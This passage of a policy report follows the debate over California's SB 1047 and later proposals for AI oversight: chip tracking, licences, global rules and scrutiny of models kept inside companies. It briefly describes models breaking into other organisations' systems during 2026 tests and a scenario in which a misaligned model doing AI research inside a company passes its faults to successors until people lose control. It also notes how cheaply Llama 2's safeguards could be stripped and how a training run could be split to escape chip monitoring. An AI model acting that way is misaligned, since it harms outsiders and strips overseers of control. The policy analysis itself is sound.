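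Open-source developers had other reasons to worry. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, said that they cannot track the changes people make to their code, and that compliance would remain a significant burden even after the amendments. The Carnegie Endowment describes one of the bill's concessions, a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). This threshold protected people who adapt models cheaply, but did less for the original developer, who might have to explain why a published model's safeguards were so easy to remove.

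Bengio did not deny that the bill could prevent some releases. He supports open source but does not think it is always good. He cited an open model that people were using on a huge scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody can recall an open model after its release. He wrote that complying with the bill would take more than a line in the terms of service for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. The decision to publish would therefore become the main safety check. He wanted a democratic process, not the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was acceptable.

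The remaining disagreement is about values. Open release spreads knowledge and weakens the largest companies' control over AI, but dangerous abilities in a released model can never be corrected. Whether open release is worth that risk depends on how dangerous the particular model is, and neither Li nor Bengio offered a way to measure that.

Li's point about universities depends on the one about open source. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, and said they would cross it only if governments invested far more in public research. The more immediate danger was that companies would stop releasing the open models students learn on. Bengio's article does not separately answer this point or her complaint about bias. He agreed with her call for a "moonshot mentality" and added that a moonshot needs rigorous safety protocols. He also wrote that both of them would prefer federal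 rules, although Li's article asks only for "uniform and well-reasoned" ones. With Congress gridlocked, he thought California should act first, as it had on green energy and privacy.

### The veto and the laws that followed

Li's article drew more attention in Washington. Eight members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom urging him to veto SB 1047, and Fortune (2024) reported that they and Nancy Pelosi sided with Li. Lovely writes in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that both the members' letter and Pelosi's statement cited the article prominently. California's legislature passed the bill anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

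Newsom's stated reason matched neither Bengio's case for the bill nor Li's case against it. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Bengio had presented the $100 million threshold as proof that the bill was moderate. Li had called it arbitrary, but she wanted a lighter burden on developers, not rules that covered more models. A fixed cost threshold does become outdated, since training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. The AI Act handles this better because the Commission must adjust its computing threshold as technology changes, and can designate a powerful model that falls below it.

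In 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement and the yearly audits and relied mostly on disclosure. Newsom signed it. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares them with California's, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois audits.

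| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Assess risks, test for safety, be able to shut down models they control, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
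| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

These laws show that legislators came to accept Bengio's central claim, that a company's promises about its most powerful models should have legal force. The Illinois law also requires yearly independent audits, as SB 1047 would have done. There is no good reason to credit his op-ed with them, since it failed to save the bill it defended and many other people campaigned for regulation over the next two years.

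## Who should oversee AI, at home and internationally

Bengio co-wrote two articles for TIME about how to check whether AI companies obey the law. In autumn 2023, he and Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin, proposed a system of public oversight with global rules. In October 2025, he and Stix wrote about the models companies use privately, which such a system can easily miss.

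### Progress, safety and participation

Bengio and Privitera began with a "trilemma" from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that studies how to involve the public in decisions about technology. People assume they must trade progress, safety and democratic participation against one another. In the Project's account, entrepreneurs tend to give up safety for progress, cautious technocrats give up participation for safety, and champions of participation give up progress.

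Bengio and Privitera argued that the three goals only seem to exclude one another. The problem is partly false polarization, in which people in opposing camps overestimate how far apart they are. There is some common ground in the AI debate. Richards, for example, was willing to back a milder declaration on extinction. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Bengio and Dean Ball, who became a White House adviser, supporting transparency, and Marcus, who is often sceptical of AI safety concerns, supporting independent oversight. In an interview with Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, Bengio also rejected the choice between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms such as bias.

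The two authors set four goals for policy: useful applications of AI, research on trustworthy AI, democratic oversight, and monitoring of AI development with outside evaluation. Progress and safety can go together in the first two, since a hospital gains more from a reliable diagnostic tool than from an unreliable one. But people who share all four goals can disagree about particular measures, because testing a model for three months delays its release by three months, and a government cannot spend the same money on both medical software and inspectors.

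Canadian commentary around that November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park discussed Bengio's views in general. Carmichael (2023), in *Amid AI worries, a fine line between caution and opportunity lost*, called him "one of the most vocal of the doomsayers" but did not mention the TIME article. Carmichael, an economics columnist, had waited months for a dermatologist who needed less than five minutes to tell him that a spot on his back was harmless. He thought a nurse practitioner with AI could handle such cases. With Canadian productivity falling, he thought the country's biggest AI risk was companies refusing to use the technology.

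Bengio and Privitera could agree with almost all of this, because useful applications are one of their goals and checking skin does not require the world's most powerful model. The column therefore works better as an example of false polarization than as a rebuttal. Carmichael answers people who fear for their jobs by saying that earlier machines created new work, but he does not answer people who fear that a developer will lose control of a model.

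### Democratic control without open access

Bengio and Privitera used "democratic oversight" to mean that the public should have a say in how AI develops, not that everyone should be able to download the most dangerous models. Similarly, voters can decide a country's policy on explosives without everyone having a right to buy them.

In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, Bengio gave a concrete reason for keeping the two apart. Meta had built protections against misuse into Llama 2, a model it let people download, but Bengio pointed out that removing them took little effort and only a few hundred dollars, so one person can undo a safety decision that a whole country has made.

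However, restricting access can weaken democratic oversight. Researchers who can't download a model need the company's permission to test it, and voters then depend on the company for facts. Public control without open access works only if somebody independent can examine the model and report what they find, so the authors' third goal depends on their fourth.

It is also unclear which public should decide. A national parliament represents its own voters, but an AI accident could harm people anywhere. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. The proposal fills a gap in Bengio and Privitera's plan, but the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decisions, which would otherwise only be recommendations.

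### Tracking the chips

Bengio and Privitera propose that monitoring begin with hardware. Governments would track who holds large stocks of advanced AI chips, and the chips would report on their use. The proposal's test case is a hidden training run on 20,000 chips.

A training run on 20,000 leading chips is hard to hide. In late 2023 the leading chip was Nvidia's H100, which cost about $25,000, so 20,000 of them would have cost about $500 million. With their servers and cooling, they would draw nearly 30 megawatts, enough for more than 20,000 American homes. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Together they would perform about 8 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about two weeks. A regulator with sales records would know that somebody had the chips. On-chip reporting could show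 that the owner was using them together for one large job, and inspectors could ask what it was.

Oversight gets harder as training becomes more efficient. If, for illustration, the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a training run that needs 20,000 chips today would need about 6,700 after one year, 2,200 after two and 740 after three. A regulator could keep lowering the reporting threshold, but it would soon be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses.

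| Case | What chip monitoring would show |
|---|---|
| A secret run on 20,000 chips in one data centre | The chips, their location and probably the run |
| The same run split among ten sites under different company names | Ten smaller jobs, unless the regulator connects the owners |
| A run of equal ability three years later on 740 chips | Probably nothing |
| Somebody removing the safeguards from a downloaded model | Nothing |
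| A known laboratory training a model it does not plan to release | A large run, but not what the model can do |

Monitoring is still worthwhile because a new ability usually appears first in a large, expensive training run. If regulators detect that run and have outsiders test the model, they have perhaps two or three years to prepare before a much smaller group can copy it. The value of the system therefore depends on how governments use the warning. It also depends on chips that can report, and the many chips already in use were not built to do so. In May 2025, US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to verify their location. That would help against smuggling, but it would not show what anybody is training on the chips.

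### Would licences concentrate power?

The plan would then require a licence to train the most powerful models, available only to laboratories that a public authority had certified as safe. However, this could create the concentration of power that Bengio and Privitera fear. Certification is another fixed cost that favours large companies, and they have good reason to lobby for requirements that only they can meet. A government can also threaten to withdraw the licence of a company that displeases it.

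In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) later distinguished three kinds of catastrophe: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Licences reduce the danger from weak actors by keeping the most powerful models away from them, but this also increases the advantage of strong actors. In an interview with Transformer, Bengio complained that such questions of power get less attention than they deserve.

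Bengio and Privitera propose putting the licensed laboratories under democratic oversight, so that the few organisations allowed to build the models do not decide alone what to build or who benefits. In his evidence to the Senate in July 2023, Bengio went further on research into defences against rogue AI. He wanted it done in several secure, decentralised laboratories under multilateral oversight, which would leave no single company or country in charge of it.

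That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it depends on overseers whom neither the companies nor the government of the day can capture, and it includes no way to guarantee that. However, power can also concentrate without licences. In April 2026 Anthropic decided, without any licensing authority, to restrict the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to US firms. Fortune (2026) reported that Bengio saw this as a problem of concentrated power. He called for a regulator similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, and for clearer duties on companies not to harm critical infrastructure in other countries. A licence could at least include conditions on who gets access, which a company acting alone sets for itself.

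### Global rules and a possible pause

Bengio and Privitera wanted binding global rules because strict rules in one country give developers a reason to train their models elsewhere. They also proposed an international scientific effort like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments.

Governments have done much more to assess the science than to set rules. Within weeks of the article, Bengio was chairing the international report, and Privitera became one of its lead writers. In September 2025 Bengio addressed the UN Security Council and took part in the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where governments can compare their policies but are not obliged to change them. In 2024 the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, opened a legally binding AI treaty for signature, but it covers human rights,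 democracy and the rule of law, and does not require governments to license laboratories or track chips.

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, was still asking nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks and disclosure of risks. If he succeeds, governments will have accepted part of Bengio and Privitera's fourth goal four years after they proposed it, though their binding global rules remain a proposal.

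The last measure in the article is a possible temporary pause in development. Bengio had already asked for one in the open letter of March 2023. He told the magazine University Affairs, in *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'*, that companies "kept doing what they were doing", although opinion among the public and decision-makers had shifted. Some companies have since written conditions for stopping into their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the developer can protect against it. But these commitments are voluntary, and competition weakens voluntary commitments.

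A pause agreed on by governments would address the competition, and chip monitoring would help them detect cheating. Bengio told TIME that states refrain from using biological weapons because they fear the weapons will turn against them. The comparison supports a pause if governments come to fear AI in the same way. But it is weak in another respect, because a pause would require governments to give up economic gains. A better AI model can earn a company billions and help a country's economy, while a biological weapon earns its owner nothing in peacetime.

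### Models that stay inside the company

Even a complete record of training runs would not show how companies use the models afterwards. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) called companies' internal and often private AI development a threat to society. In a summary written the day the piece appeared, Bengio said that transparency and effective public oversight are essential to managing AI's course safely.

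Stix had made the case in detail six months earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper with Matteo Pistillo and others. They expected the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, and found almost no rules for that stage. Gülen (2025) explained in *Why we must govern AI used inside tech companies* that a public release attracts scrutiny that internal use does not.

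If a company finishes training a model in January and releases it in July, a law triggered by release doesn't apply for the first six months. During that time, thousands of copies may be writing the company's software, including the code that trains the next model and the code meant to keep models secure. If the company never releases the model, the law never applies. For example, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months.

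Stix and her co-authors worried about two outcomes. A model with the wrong goals could do AI research inside the company and pass its faults on to its successors, until people lost control. Or the model could work exactly as intended and give its owner enormous power before anybody outside noticed. Safety testing helps with the first problem but hardly at all with the second, because a company seeking power would want a perfectly obedient model. That is a good reason to demand public oversight as well as technical safeguards.

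Software that can reach other computers can harm outsiders even when a company uses it only privately, unlike a prototype car driven on the carmaker's own track. In 2026, models from several companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The tests prove that a model can harm outsiders without a public release, but they do not establish how often everyday internal use goes wrong. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reported in October that Bengio, Hinton and more than 400 colleagues wanted models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default.

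Companies may also protect themselves less carefully than they protect their customers. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quoted the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan and Manning had written a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are better placed to know than most outsiders.

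### Evaluators inside the companies

"Transparency" could mean several things here. A company could publish what its internal models can do, but full details might help thieves and competitors. It could tell only a regulator, as California's SB 53 requires for summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Or it could let independent experts examine the models, so the company doesn't choose everything they see.

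The two leading companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Stix led AI governance work at Apollo when she and Bengio wrote their article, so her employer has an interest in the kind of access she recommends.

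Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have state authority, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. The AI evaluators are there because the companies agreed to have them. Bengio and Stix asked for both transparency and public oversight, and this arrangement is real progress on transparency but much less on public oversight.

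Whether the law should require such checks is still disputed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. This does not answer the accusation, because a company can adopt safeguards voluntarily and still oppose a law that would require it to keep them.

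The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed giving everybody access to the models instead. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and not to Bengio and Stix. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would also require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days first. Millions of users would then find faults that a handful of evaluators might miss, and no company could get far ahead in secret.

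*Beware delaying public deployment* also warns that holding models back may leave society unprepared when a much stronger one appears. But it accepts that delay could be better for preventing catastrophic misuse, since it gives defenders time with the stronger model before attackers get it. That exception matters most for the models Bengio worries about. Ninety days of public use would be a dangerous way to find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and testing by six evaluators with full access would be safer.
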